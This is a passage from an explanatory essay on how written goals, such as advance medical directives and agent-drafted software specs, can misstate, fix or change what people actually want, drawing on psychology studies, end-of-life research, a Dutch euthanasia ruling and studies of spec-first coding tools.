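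People can even come to hold an opinion they never gave, as Strandberg and colleagues found when they secretly reversed people's political answers and had some of them explain the false answers aloud. An earlier paper, *The cognitive impact of past behavior*, reports an experiment in which researchers falsely told participants that they had unknowingly expressed support for or opposition to a university's comprehensive exams. This feedback changed their attitudes and their later decisions. Some of the change came from thinking about the exams' consequences, but some did not. People seem to have reasoned that if they had supported something before, they were probably in favour of it.

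An agent can accidentally put someone in this position by summarising a conversation, getting one point wrong and presenting the result as what the customer said. Customers who notice will correct it. Those who don't may go on wanting what they always wanted, as Joan does about overdraft fees, and then the page is a misstatement. Or they may read the line later, assume they must have had a reason for it and start to want what it says, which would be alteration. The experiments suggest that alteration is more likely when the form also asks them to justify the line, and less likely when they have strong evidence of their own about what they want, as Joan does every time a bill bounces.

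### Preferences that fade once the decision is over

The students Simon and colleagues studied changed their minds in a similar way but soon changed back. In the first experiment, 28 students imagined that they were about to graduate and rated how much they would like various features of a job. They then chose between two offers. One came with a private office and an 18-minute commute, but little holiday and a salary $600 below average. The other came with more holiday and a salary $800 above average, but a cubicle and a 35-minute commute.

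By the time they chose, students rated the good points of their preferred job more highly than before and minded its drawbacks less. On a combined measure, the gap between students who chose one job and those who chose the other grew from 0.41 to 0.95. Simon and colleagues think people do this to reach a decision, because it's easier to choose when one option looks clearly better. The shift mostly strengthened students' existing leanings rather than reversing them. A week later the gap was 0.10, no larger than at the start.

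By the definitions used here, the extra enthusiasm was close to a passing answer. An agent that asked these students for a spec of their ideal job just after they chose would have recorded an exaggerated version of what they wanted a week earlier and a week later. Simon and colleagues suggest that this temporary exaggeration may also explain why people buy things that end up unused in a cupboard.

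The fading was less complete than their summary implies. Students also rated the importance of each aspect of a job from 0 to 8. At first, the aspects on which their eventual choice was better and those on which it was worse both averaged 5.7. When they chose, the averages were 5.9 and 4.6, and a week later they were 5.2 and 4.8. About a third of the difference remained, although with so few students this could be chance.

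The second experiment retested its 82 students within about 15 minutes, and the shifts had faded in three of four groups. The exception was the group who picked the better-paid job, which was 63 percent of the students who faced that choice. Simon and colleagues argue that this group's shift must also fade within a week, because it did in the first experiment, but that evidence comes from only about 16 people.

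Nothing in the study reinforced the preferences, either. Before the final ratings, students learned that both companies had been taken over and had moved out of state, so neither job was available. The choice was imaginary, had no consequences and was over. Simon and colleagues say their results apply to decisions that people stop thinking about once they have made them. They expect shifts to last longer when people are new to a subject and learn from the decision, or when they keep thinking about it, like a driver who remembers the car she didn't buy whenever she fills the tank. A software spec is often both new to the customer and in constant use.

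### What makes a written goal last

Comparing the studies suggests that a goal is more likely to last if the person put some effort into stating it. Marking an item worked better than skipping one, and explaining a false answer aloud worked better than confirming it. But a question is less likely to have any effect if the goal takes effort to carry out. A goal that Joan had to argue for and can pursue without effort, like separate spending in an app that does the sorting, has both advantages.

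Rereading is a plausible cause, but there is little direct evidence for it. Wood and colleagues suggest that people might need repeated questions because the effect of a single one fades, but weekly prompts at Heriot-Watt didn't increase tutorial attendance. Rereading can also either strengthen or weaken a goal. Each time Joan opens the project, she may be reminded that she wants separate spending, or she may wonder why she asked for it. She can't do either if she has forgotten what the page contains, as some patients forget what is in their advance directives.

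Acting on a goal probably has a larger effect. Each payday transfer gives Joan evidence that she is someone who saves, much as the students took their supposed past support for the exams as evidence of what they believed. The transfers also build up a sum she would be sorry to lose. But acting on a goal can also end it. Spangenberg and colleagues describe research in which people who had stated an intention to choose something no longer had it at the front of their minds after making the choice. That suits a goal like "find a cheaper electricity supplier" but would be a problem for one like "save every month".

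Publicity is different because it can lead people to keep defending a written goal after they stop wanting it. If Joan's husband has read the page, she may defend separate spending, and even praise the finished feature, to avoid looking fickle. To find out whether she still holds the goal, someone would have to ask her confidentially or let her turn the feature off without telling anyone. Leaving it on would show that she does, while quietly turning it off would show that she had been standing by an answer she no longer believed in.

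## Whether written medical wishes keep matching what patients want

A woman who signs an advance directive at 68 may be unable to speak when a doctor reads it 12 years later, so she couldn't tell the doctor if her wishes had changed. Researchers have tested how long such wishes last by asking people the same questions about treatment months or years apart.

### How often people give the same answer twice

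*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research on whether these preferences change and found 24 studies with usable figures. In 17 of them, more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill people tended to have steadier preferences than older people without serious illnesses, and refusals of treatment tended to be steadier than requests for it.

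A national survey of older Americans, with one of the longest gaps between interviews, asked whether they would accept life-prolonging treatment near the end of life if they were severely disabled, and if they were in severe pain. About 600 people answered each question in both 2012 and 2018. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* that 86 percent gave the same answer about disability both times, and 76 percent did so about pain.

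The question is less hypothetical for patients who are already very ill. *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* followed 104 people who had to choose between life-prolonging care and comfort care. After a month, 81 percent made the same choice. During follow-up of up to three months, 32 percent changed their minds at least once.

A newer review seems to contradict the older one. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) covered 25 studies published since 2014, with 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, half or more of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

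Much of the disagreement comes from how the reviews count changes. Murali and colleagues classified a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, and used the highest figure when a study reported several. By that standard, the more often researchers ask, the more change they find. Suppose any two consecutive answers match 85 percent of the time. With two interviews, 15 percent of patients will have changed. With seven interviews, the most in any of these studies, the figure is 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62 percent, even though patients are no more changeable. Among the better studies in the review, each extra interview was associated with about 7 percentage points more change.

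If a patient changes their mind in March and changes it back in April, their directive still matches their wishes when a doctor reads it in July. The share of old answers that match current ones is therefore more useful for judging whether directives are reliable than the share of people who ever wavered, though it can also mislead.

### How much of the agreement is chance

Suppose 90 percent of people refuse a ventilator in some imagined illness, and that nobody has a settled view. Each time they hear the question, they work out an answer afresh, and each person has a 90 percent chance of refusing. The chance of refusing twice is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance of accepting twice is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. So 82 percent of people will give the same answer both times, although none of them had a lasting preference. In general, if a share *p* of people want treatment at both interviews, chance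 alone produces agreement of

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Chance agreement is lowest, at 50 percent, when opinion is evenly divided. The table applies the formula to the two studies above. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how far people's answers got from chance agreement toward perfect agreement. It is 0 if answers match no more often than chance and 1 if they always match.

| Question | Time between answers | Wanted treatment | Same answer twice | Expected by chance | Agreement beyond chance |
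|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe disability | 6 years | 16% | 86% | 73% | 0.5 |
| Severe pain | 6 years | 27% | 76% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Advanced cancer | 1 month | 53% | 81% | 50% | 0.6 |

These are estimates. The first two rows are based on the split of opinion in the whole survey, which hardly changed in six years. The figure for the cancer patients is based on the assumption that their split was the same a month later. Even so, the cancer patients did better compared with chance than people did on the disability question, although they matched their earlier answers less often and were asked again after a much shorter time.

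The disability figures look even worse when compared with a simple guess. A doctor who had never met these people and assumed they would all refuse treatment would have been right about 84 percent of the time in 2018. Using their 2012 answers would have raised that only to 86 percent. For the cancer patients, the same kind of guess would be right only about half the time, so their earlier answers were much more informative.

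Old answers matter most for people who want something unusual, but unusual answers are also the least likely to last. Of those who refused treatment for severe disability in 2012, 92 percent refused again. The 2012 refusers made up 84 percent of the sample, so they account for about 77 of the 86 percentage points of agreement. The other 9 points must come from the 16 percent who had wanted treatment, so only a little over half of that group still wanted it.

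Careless answers may be part of the reason. If 5 percent of the people who would refuse tick the wrong box, they add about 4 people in every 100 to a group of only 16. A request for every possible treatment is therefore worth checking with the patient while she can still answer, and overriding it without asking would be wrong about half the time.

### People who have already written a directive

The surveys include many people who have never written down their wishes. Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were steadier among people who had engaged in advance care planning, which means thinking about, discussing and often recording wishes for future care. Writing down their wishes may have helped settle their preferences, or people with firmer views may have been more likely to plan.

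The chance problem also makes directive holders look steadier. Gallo, Abshire and colleagues, in *Advance directives, medical conditions, and preferences for end-of-life care among physicians*, studied 898 doctors who had attended the same medical school and who answered questionnaires between 1999 and 2011. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors had to imagine irreversible brain damage that left them unable to recognise people or speak understandably but wasn't killing them. Sixty-one percent declined most treatments, and 14 percent wanted most of them. Doctors without a directive tended to want more treatment, so directive holders were more likely to give the common answer, which people repeat most often anyway. Among the doctors who wanted the most treatment, those without a directive were less likely to change their minds.

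Randomised trials of help with planning provide a better test. Murali and colleagues found three, and planning did not significantly affect whether patients changed their preferences in any of them. Among the better studies in the review, those with a planning session between interviews found 20 percentage points more change than those without, though this could have been chance. *Stability and change in patient preferences and spouse substituted judgments*, which followed dialysis patients for a year, also found that having a living will had little effect on change. Selection probably explains most of the stability in directive holders' preferences. Writing could still have a small effect, especially as a planning session may make some people reconsider and help others decide.

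In the Netherlands, van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, followed more than 5,700 people who already had a directive. Every 18 months, those who had been through an event such as an illness or a death in the family reported whether their views on the end of life had changed. Each time, 97 or 98 percent said their views were the same or had become stronger.

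However, the researchers relied on people to notice that their preferences had changed, rather than asking again and comparing the answers. People are bad at noticing such changes. *False Memories for End-of-Life Decisions* (Sharman et al., 2008) describes interviews with 401 older adults about which treatments they would want in various illnesses. A year later, the same people answered again and tried to recall their first answers. On average, about a third had changed their answer, and in 75 percent of those cases they wrongly remembered giving the same answer the first time. The relatives and friends who might have to decide for them missed the change 86 percent of the time.

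If the Dutch participants were equally forgetful, the 3 percent who reported a change or some doubt would correspond to about 12 percent whose views had shifted. This estimate is rough, because most of the participants had joined a right-to-die association and had probably thought harder about the subject than most people. Still, it makes the 97 percent who reported neither much weaker evidence that wishes stay the same.

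False memory also weakens the usual safeguard, which is to tell people to review their directives. A man who now wants a feeding tube, and believes he always did, has no reason to reread his form. If his doctor asks whether he is still happy with it, he will honestly say yes. It would be safer for the doctor to have him fill out a blank form every few years and compare it with the old one.

### How illness changes what people want

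A directive can record a patient's goal accurately and later go out of date because something other than writing it down changed the goal. Illness is the most obvious cause, since people fill in directives partly by imagining conditions they have never had.

Those imagined judgements shift even over a few months. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes a study in which 50 older people judged conditions such as coma, uncontrolled pain and the inability to reason or remember, then judged them again 5 to 16 months later. Of those who had first called one of the four most severe conditions worse than death, between a quarter and a third later rated it better than death.

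People who become disabled often adapt in ways they didn't foresee. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger called this the disability paradox in 1999, after finding that 54 percent of people with serious, lasting disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Someone imagining life in a wheelchair tends to think about the stairs she can't climb, and is less likely to picture an ordinary day two years later, when she has moved to a ground-floor flat and is thinking about everyday problems unrelated to her disability.

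Adaptation should make people more willing to accept treatment than they had predicted. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a review of research on older people with several illnesses, reports that most were willing to receive treatments such as resuscitation or a ventilator in their current health. Fewer wanted them when they imagined being terminally ill or dependent on others. This fits adaptation but doesn't prove it, because the imagined conditions were also worse than the real ones.

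Illness also doesn't change everyone's preferences in the same direction. According to Murali and colleagues, patients recently in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, while in another study those in poor health were more likely to switch to wanting to die in an institution. Patients who felt hopeless came to favour quality of life over length of life, and those who misunderstood their prognosis came to favour more aggressive care. Across nine studies of the relationship, Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in preferences. So a doctor can't correct an old directive by assuming that sick people always want more treatment, or always less.

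Some changes in what patients want are also brief. Murali and colleagues cite a study that measured terminally ill patients' will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their symptoms and mood. If a patient refuses treatment on a bad night, her directive from five years earlier may be a better guide to what she wants than that refusal.

Other apparent changes in patients' wishes come from conditions that nobody wrote down. *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)* describes a fit older woman who told a clinician, "I would never want to be on machines". When the clinician asked if she would accept them for a short time if she was likely to recover, she was no longer sure. In *Me & My Wishes Videos*, Neller, Towsley and Wong (2020) found that care home residents with dementia, filmed talking about their wishes, would accept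 many treatments if they were temporary, relieved suffering or could return them to their usual health. The residents' filmed wishes about fluids through a drip differed from their medical records 57 percent of the time. A form with one box per treatment has no room for a condition such as "only for a week", so it can misstate a patient's wishes from the day the patient signs it.

### The case against living wills

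Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider made the best-known practical case against living wills in *Enough* (2004). They argued that a living will works only if people write one, know what they will want, and express it clearly. The document must then reach the right doctor, and someone must understand it and act on it. They thought the evidence for each of these steps was poor. They called the continued enthusiasm for living wills "the triumph of dogma over inquiry, and hope over experience", according to Relias Media's *Research says living wills won't guarantee patients' wishes*. They preferred health care proxies, which are simpler because the patient only has to choose a person.

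*What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) extended the criticism from documents to the whole planning process. It lists eight steps that must all go right, from the patient identifying her values to the health system paying for the care she wants. If each step independently worked 90 percent of the time, all eight would work only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). The steps are probably not independent, since a hospital that loses directives may be bad at other steps too, but the calculation shows how a plan can fail without anyone making a gross error.

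Morrison and colleagues also cite reviews of earlier research and five large trials in which planning made no meaningful difference to patients' quality of life, their use of health care or whether their care matched their goals. One of the five, the 2020 trial of pre-ticked forms by Halpern's team, shouldn't be counted because it didn't compare planning with usual care. The other four still included more than 14,000 patients.

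They also worry about harm. They say that during the Covid-19 pandemic, some overwhelmed hospitals based treatment decisions on written documents when staff should have talked to patients or their families. A patient may have been able to explain that she never meant the form to cover an illness she could recover from.

A Melbourne trial that Karen Detering and colleagues reported in 2010 is better evidence that planning helps families than that it changes care. They randomly assigned 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over to usual care or to planning with a trained facilitator. Among those who died within six months, staff knew and followed the wishes of 25 out of 29 in the planning group, compared with 8 out of 27 in the usual-care group. But if nobody had asked a usual-care patient about her wishes, she counted as a failure even if she received the care she would have chosen. The families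 of those in the planning group also had less stress, anxiety and depression.

The critics also face a measurement problem. Many studies judge whether care matched a patient's goals by comparing it with what the patient had said or written earlier. Suppose a man refused ventilation on his form, changed his mind in hospital and went on a ventilator at his own request. A researcher with only the form would conclude that his care went against his wishes. Trials may therefore miss some of the benefit of planning when it helps people reconsider what they want.

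Some defenders of advance care planning accept that it often fails but want to improve it. *The development and feasibility study of Multidisciplinary Timely Undertaken Advance Care Planning* argues that clinicians should be more involved in recording the circumstances behind a patient's wishes. Such a record might have helped the woman who ruled out machines. Morrison and colleagues would rather spend the effort on choosing a proxy early and having good conversations when a real decision has to be made.

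Rebecca Sudore and Terri Fried had already proposed something between the two in 2010. They argued that planning should focus mainly on preparing patients and their proxies to make decisions when they arise, and less on fixing treatment choices years ahead. In their approach, the patient chooses a suitable proxy who agrees to the role. She works out what matters to her, perhaps by talking about how a relative died, and returns to the subject as her health changes. She also says how much leeway the proxy has to depart from her stated wishes.

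Patients differ in how strictly they want their stated wishes followed. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway a doctor and proxy should have to override that answer if they thought doing so was in the patient's interest. While 39 percent would allow no leeway, 31 percent would allow complete leeway. Two patients could therefore tick the same box about dialysis, one meaning it as an order and the other as a suggestion, and a form that doesn't ask about leeway would treat them the same way.

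Proxies don't solve the problem of unstable wishes, though. In the year-long study of dialysis patients, spouses' judgements of what the patients would want bore little resemblance to what the patients said. Sharman's results suggest that proxies also fail to notice when the patient's wishes change. But unlike written instructions, proxies can respond to things the patient never imagined, such as a new drug or an unexpectedly good chance of recovery.

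### Which self should decide

Even if a document records perfectly what someone wanted, it's hard to know whether to follow it once she has dementia and seems to want something else. Philosophers usually discuss the case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described in 1991. She enjoyed painting, peanut butter sandwiches and mystery novels, although she didn't seem to follow the plots. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, imagined that a woman like Margo had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any other serious illness once she had dementia. He asked what doctors should do if she then caught pneumonia.

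In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin argues that they should follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as comfort and enjoyment, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole go well. A scholar may have a critical interest in not ending her life unable to think, even if she wouldn't suffer. Margo still has experiential interests, but she can no longer judge what would make her whole life better. Her earlier judgement is therefore the only one available, and it covers her last years too. She hasn't withdrawn it by enjoying a sandwich, since that doesn't involve reconsidering how she wants to live.

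Rebecca Dresser, a specialist in law and medical ethics, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people view their lives as a whole in the way Dworkin's argument requires, since many take life one day at a time. Those who do write directives know little about dementia, and by the time they could learn what it is like, they can no longer revise the document. Dementia may also change someone so much that it is unclear why the earlier person should decide for the later one. Dresser would let Margo have her antibiotics, because she is alive now and evidently enjoys her life.

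Some evidence supports Dresser's point about ignorance. *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning*, a study of people with dementia and their families, found that participants' wishes often came from frightening images of the disease, which may not match how people with advanced dementia experience their lives. Relatives struggled to decide between the person's earlier requests and apparent current wishes. But Dresser's point can't fully answer Dworkin. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood may know exactly what a transfusion is like, and most people would hesitate to give him one just because dementia had made him forget his religion.

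Both arguments assume that the directive expresses what the earlier person thought. Suppose instead that Ellen and Ruth filled in directives at a clinic on the same morning, and neither had a view on choosing between comfort and a longer life. Comfort was already ticked on Ellen's form and life extension on Ruth's, and neither woman changed it. Twelve years later, both have dementia, are as cheerful as Margo, and have pneumonia. If the doctors follow the forms, Ruth gets antibiotics and Ellen may not.

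Dworkin's argument doesn't support this difference, because he wants doctors to respect a person's convictions about her life, and neither woman expressed any. The problem wouldn't be rare if clinics used such forms. The larger of Halpern's trials suggests that about four in ten of the comfort choices on a form like Ellen's depend on the tick or the order.

It would be different if Ellen had come to hold the goal on her form. Perhaps she thought about it on the way home, told her daughters that she didn't want to be kept alive, and said so again after visiting a friend in intensive care. People also get convictions from sermons and chance remarks, so Dworkin would have no good reason to reject hers because it began with an X printed on a form. On his view, her conviction counts if she held it afterwards, and her daughters' accounts would be better evidence of that than the form.

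Dresser thinks both women should get antibiotics because both are enjoying life, so how their forms came to be ticked hardly matters to her. The tick could matter to her if Ellen and Ruth were permanently unconscious. Doctors would then have no present experience to guide them and might turn to the forms. A pre-ticked answer would therefore carry the most weight when the patient can do nothing to contradict it.

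### The Dutch euthanasia case

A Dutch court case tested these ideas on a real document. Dutch law lets a doctor end the life of a patient who can no longer express her will if she asked for this in writing while she still could. The law also requires, among other things, that the patient's suffering be unbearable and have no prospect of improvement.

In 2012, soon after a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, a woman wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband. She absolutely did not want to go into an institution for people with dementia. When she revised the text in 2015, she still expressed her horror of such a place, but she now asked for euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right, and at her request.

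She moved into a nursing home in early 2016, at 74. She was distressed for much of the day and often said she wanted to die, but at other times she said it wasn't so bad yet. The home's doctor concluded that she no longer understood what euthanasia was and that she was suffering unbearably. After talking to the family and two independent doctors, the doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. She stirred and tried to get up while the doctor was giving the lethal injection, and her family held her down.

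Read literally, the 2015 text left the decision to the woman, so nobody could act until she asked, and the request lapsed once she lost the capacity to ask. It can also be read as a request for euthanasia if she ended up with advanced dementia in a nursing home, with the words about timing applying only while she could still choose. The second reading explains why she wrote a document for a time when she might be unable to speak, but the literal reading gives weight to her change of wording.

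A medical tribunal gave the doctor a warning because the request wasn't clear enough, while a criminal court acquitted the doctor of murder. In April 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court let the acquittal stand and set aside the tribunal's decision. It ruled that a doctor should work out what the patient intended by a written request from all the circumstances as well as the literal words. The request must still cover the situation in which the patient can no longer express their will. The doctor must also look for signs in the patient's later words or behaviour that the request no longer applies. But the court accepted that this woman's dementia was too advanced for her remarks to count as withdrawing her request.

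The ruling treats the text as evidence of a goal the patient held, so bad wording need not override that goal. That seems right for misstatements, but it gives a lot of power to whoever interprets the text. Her husband and doctor could report what she used to say, but Sharman's research suggests that even well-meaning relatives may misremember it. This directive was about ending her life, so misreading it would be more serious than misreading an ordinary one, which might lead to an unwanted week on a ventilator.

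Dworkin's view supports the doctor only if the second reading is correct. The woman's dread of living with dementia in an institution looks like a critical interest, but if she also cared about choosing when to die, the doctor overrode that part of the interest. On Dresser's view, her distress in the nursing home counts heavily, but so do her remarks that it wasn't so bad yet, and a doctor should first try everything that might improve her days. Her attempt to get up might have been a reflex or an objection, and nobody could ask her which it was.

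She could have answered some of these questions in 2015 if someone had asked her. She could have stated in the document who should judge when the time had come if she no longer could, and what to do if she later said "not yet". She might have found those questions harder than the ones she did answer, or had no settled view on them.

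## How spec-first agent tools produce a written goal

The user of a coding agent can answer questions when the work starts. Several tools now organise that conversation and turn it into a document. The three used in the most public repositories are GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro, and Fission AI's OpenSpec.

### From a short request to working code

The customer may only need to write a sentence. In Spec Kit, Joan would type a command and a broad description of what she wants and why. The coding agent then generates the full spec, according to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025). Kiro's agent turns her request into a requirements document with user stories (short statements of who wants what) and acceptance criteria (conditions the finished app must meet). OpenSpec starts with a proposal for a change, followed by specs, a design and a list of tasks.

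The tools differ in detail, but the work runs roughly like this:

| Step | Who supplies the content | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The person | Everything |
| Questions | The agent picks the questions and the person answers them | The answers, and anything else they think to add |
| Draft spec | The agent | Any line, by editing it or asking for a new draft |
| Approval | The person | Whether to go ahead |
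| Plan and task list | The agent, within any technical limits the person sets | Both documents, and the spec behind them |
| Code | The agent | The spec, at the cost of redoing work |
| Tests | Mostly the agent | What counts as passing |

People can skip or reorder some of these steps. In GitHub's *Spec Kit*, the command that makes the agent ask about unclear points is optional, though GitHub recommends using it before planning. Kiro has a quick mode that asks clarifying questions and then writes the requirements, design and task list in one pass, according to third-party documentation from Plannotator. Kiro also lets people start from a technical design and work back to the requirements, so what the customer wants can be written down after someone has decided how to build it.

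The tools also handle approval differently. Agarwal and colleagues compared the tools' documentation and found that Kiro prompts the user for approval between phases, Spec Kit waits for the user to run each step, and OpenSpec requires no approval. In Spec Kit, Joan approves the draft in practice by typing the next command, whether or not she has read it.

The tools can also check the finished code. Newer versions of Spec Kit have a final step that compares the code with the spec, plan and tasks, and GitHub tells users to keep going until the code matches them. But this comparison can't reveal that the spec was wrong. Joan wanted to stop paying overdraft fees, but the goal on her page is "reduce total monthly spending". An agent could build charts that help her spend less and pass every test it wrote for them, and she would still get no warning before a bill bounced. Agarwal and colleagues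 point out that when one agent writes the spec, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can spread to all three.

The tools' makers say the process captures what people want. Kiro's *From chat to specs* promises that the tool will find and resolve ambiguities before coding begins, and that people can review, modify and approve the direction. Apoorv Gupta (2026), a Microsoft engineer, argues in *A Spec-First Approach to AI-Native Engineering* that good specs capture intent. He thinks software often disappoints because meaning gets lost as people's needs become requirements, requirements become design, design becomes code, and code moves to testing and release.

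Gupta's account starts with an existing need. It covers recording and misstating that need, but not customers who form a goal while reading the draft, or who answer a question and then forget about it. An agent that resolves an ambiguity may be getting a customer to choose between two things when she hadn't meant either.

### Who writes the specs and who reads them

Only two of the 21 people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed used a spec-first tool with its default settings. Eight extended an existing tool, and 11 built their own tool or workflow. The researchers also analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, and selected 266 repositories from their much larger collection of spec files. They chose popular repositories with an open licence and at least ten commits (saved sets of changes) to their specs, which excluded most homework and abandoned experiments.

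Nearly all the interviewees had agents draft their specs, then reviewed the result, having supplied the intent. They wrote specs themselves mainly when the work was very uncertain. Twelve developed specs through conversation or research with an agent, and six started from documents colleagues had written. Five derived specs from existing code, which shows what a program does but not necessarily what anyone wanted it to do.

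The study's appendix lists how each interviewee reviewed specs. Eight of them had made and released a spec-first tool, and the other 13 had only used such tools.

| How they reviewed specs | Tool makers | Tool users |
|---|---|---|
| Read them in full | 4 | 3 |
| Read them in part or skimmed them | 1 | 6 |
| Left it mainly to other agents | 1 | 4 |
| Not classified | 2 | 0 |

Ten of the 13 users didn't fully read the specs that stated what they wanted. Partial reading can be sensible, because much of a spec is background for the agent, and a person can concentrate on the problem statement, the main decisions and the acceptance criteria. But ten of the 21 interviewees approved a spec and then let agents implement it with little supervision, and only three of those ten read specs in full. Another three read them in part, and three left the reading mainly to agents, although two of these still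 set acceptance criteria or defined tests themselves.

Length is one obvious reason people don't read specs in full. A typical Spec Kit spec in the sample had 1,286 words and a typical Kiro requirements document had 877, so Joan's five lines are unusually short. Several users complained that long agent-written specs were hard to read. The users who read everything mostly worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specs together.

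The repositories contain little evidence that a second person read the specs. Of the spec files with a recorded history, 98.3 percent had a single author, and in 63 percent of repositories only one person had ever changed any spec. Bots wrote 68.5 percent of the comments attached to particular lines of specs. The "author" here is the account that saved the file, so an agent may have written every word. Colleagues may also have discussed a spec in a meeting or chat that the repository doesn't record.

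Most files also had only one recorded commit, but this figure exaggerates how rarely people revised them. OpenSpec moves the spec for every completed change to a new folder, which cuts the file off from its earlier history. Among the specs that OpenSpec keeps as lasting descriptions of a feature, just under half had a single commit.

### What the template contributes

The tools also supply the headings. Among OpenSpec's lasting feature specs, 81 percent had a section called "requirements", and 87 percent of files from another tool, Conductor, had one called "acceptance criteria". Half of the main Spec Kit specs still had the template's word "mandatory" in brackets. Forty headings appeared in most files of at least one type, and 30 of them were that common in only one type. Two customers with the same wishes could therefore get differently organised documents if their developers had installed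 different tools.

The same headings can still cover very different content, so this doesn't show that templates determine what people ask for. OpenSpec and Spec Kit both tell users to keep technical detail out of the spec, but people and agents often include it anyway. An AI model judged a sample of 1,000 files and found such detail in about 78 percent of them. For example, a spec for Joan's app might name a database. Joan has no opinion about databases, so the agent would have made that choice, even though the spec has her name at the top.

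People can't tell from a template when they have said enough. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* points out that someone can fill in every section and still leave assumptions unstated, which the agent may then replace with its own. One developer in that study described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't". Once the code is written, it's hard to tell which assumptions came from the person.

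The same study offers some support for careful specs. Its researchers scored 114 repositories on qualities such as clarity, completeness and consistency. Bug fixes made up 11.8 percent of commits in the top-scoring third and 20.4 percent in the bottom third. But the best-scoring repositories also had about four times as many contributors, so they may have differed in many other ways. A spec can also be clear, complete and consistent but describe something the customer doesn't want.

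People seem to hold on to goals more firmly when they have put effort into stating them, and skimming a draft written by an agent takes very little effort. A skimmed spec may therefore be less likely to change what somebody wants than one they wrote themselves, but more likely to contain misstatements and passing answers. It could still change what they want, because in the autocomplete experiments described earlier, people's attitudes moved towards the AI suggestions they had seen while writing.

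### Whether drafting clarifies a goal or creates one

Agarwal and colleagues classified four interviewees as reporting that drafting a spec clarified their thinking or intent, and another five as finding gaps in their intent when they read an agent's draft. One of them reads each draft asking, "is that what I want?"

Suppose the agent drafts a line about sending Joan's spending reports to an accountant. She may realise that she has always wanted her finances to stay private, and delete it. The draft has then helped her record an old goal. Or she may never have thought about an accountant, like the idea and start looking for one, in which case the draft has helped her form a new goal. Either would feel to her like getting clearer about what she wanted. The interviewees described the process from memory, and nobody had measured their goals before the draft appeared.

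The study has other limits. Its volunteers were probably more enthusiastic about specs than most developers. One researcher did the first round of qualitative coding for each batch of material, and the team didn't measure agreement between independent coders. OpenSpec supplied 78 percent of the files in the repository sample. Most importantly, the researchers claim only associations, and AI models were improving while people adopted specs. Several interviewees couldn't tell whether specs or better models had helped. One team on Reddit had compared spec-first work with direct prompting and said it "couldn't prove it improved the code", though spec-first work used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for).

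Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from making developers think before they delegate. To test this, they propose the three-way comparison mentioned earlier, in which developers give the agent their spec, write one but withhold it, or write none. The tasks would be the same for everyone. Possible results include:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Giving the spec beats withholding it, which is no better than writing none | The agent benefits from having the text |
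| Giving and withholding do equally well, and both beat writing none | Writing helps the developer |
| Giving beats withholding, which beats writing none | Both |
| All three do equally well | Neither, at least on these tasks |
| Withholding does worse than writing none | Writing uses up time or ties developers to a poor plan |

The second result would be awkward for companies that sell specs as a way to inform agents, since writing the same thing in a notebook might help just as much. It would also be the hardest to interpret. A developer who has just written a page about session timeouts will probably mention them when prompting the agent, so some of the withheld spec would reach it anyway. The researchers could reduce this problem by having everyone write the prompt before the spec and send it unchanged, but then writing the spec could not improve the prompt. Recording what each developer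 tells the agent would at least show how much of the spec reached it.

The test also assumes that developers write the spec, but agents usually draft it. The test could add a fourth group, whose agents would draft a spec and use it without showing it to the developers. If this group did as well as developers who reviewed their agents' drafts, the review would have added little.

Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether specs change goals, because researchers who assign everyone the same task also decide what counts as success. A developer who comes to want something different would score badly. To detect a change, the researchers would have to let people commission software for themselves and measure their goals before and after. Agarwal and colleagues present their comparison as future research and report no results from it. The earlier studies they review are mostly small, including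 one of four projects and one of a course with 14 students. The largest examined 88,052 pull requests (proposed changes to code) in ordinary projects for signs of specification, but didn't assign anyone to write a spec or work without one.

### Answering questions makes people check less

The agent's questions can affect how carefully people read what comes next. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people who used an AI assistant to plan everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. Each person worked through three scenarios. The assistant asked a random half of the participants two questions about their preferences before it answered, and answered the rest straight away.

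Every scenario had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a matter of taste. In one, participants needed a smart lock within a week, and could either install it themselves or have someone do it. The researchers prepared all the answers in advance and showed each person three. One answer met every requirement, and the other two each broke one requirement. A faulty answer might match a participant's preference for installing the lock herself but recommend one that took two weeks to arrive.

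| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

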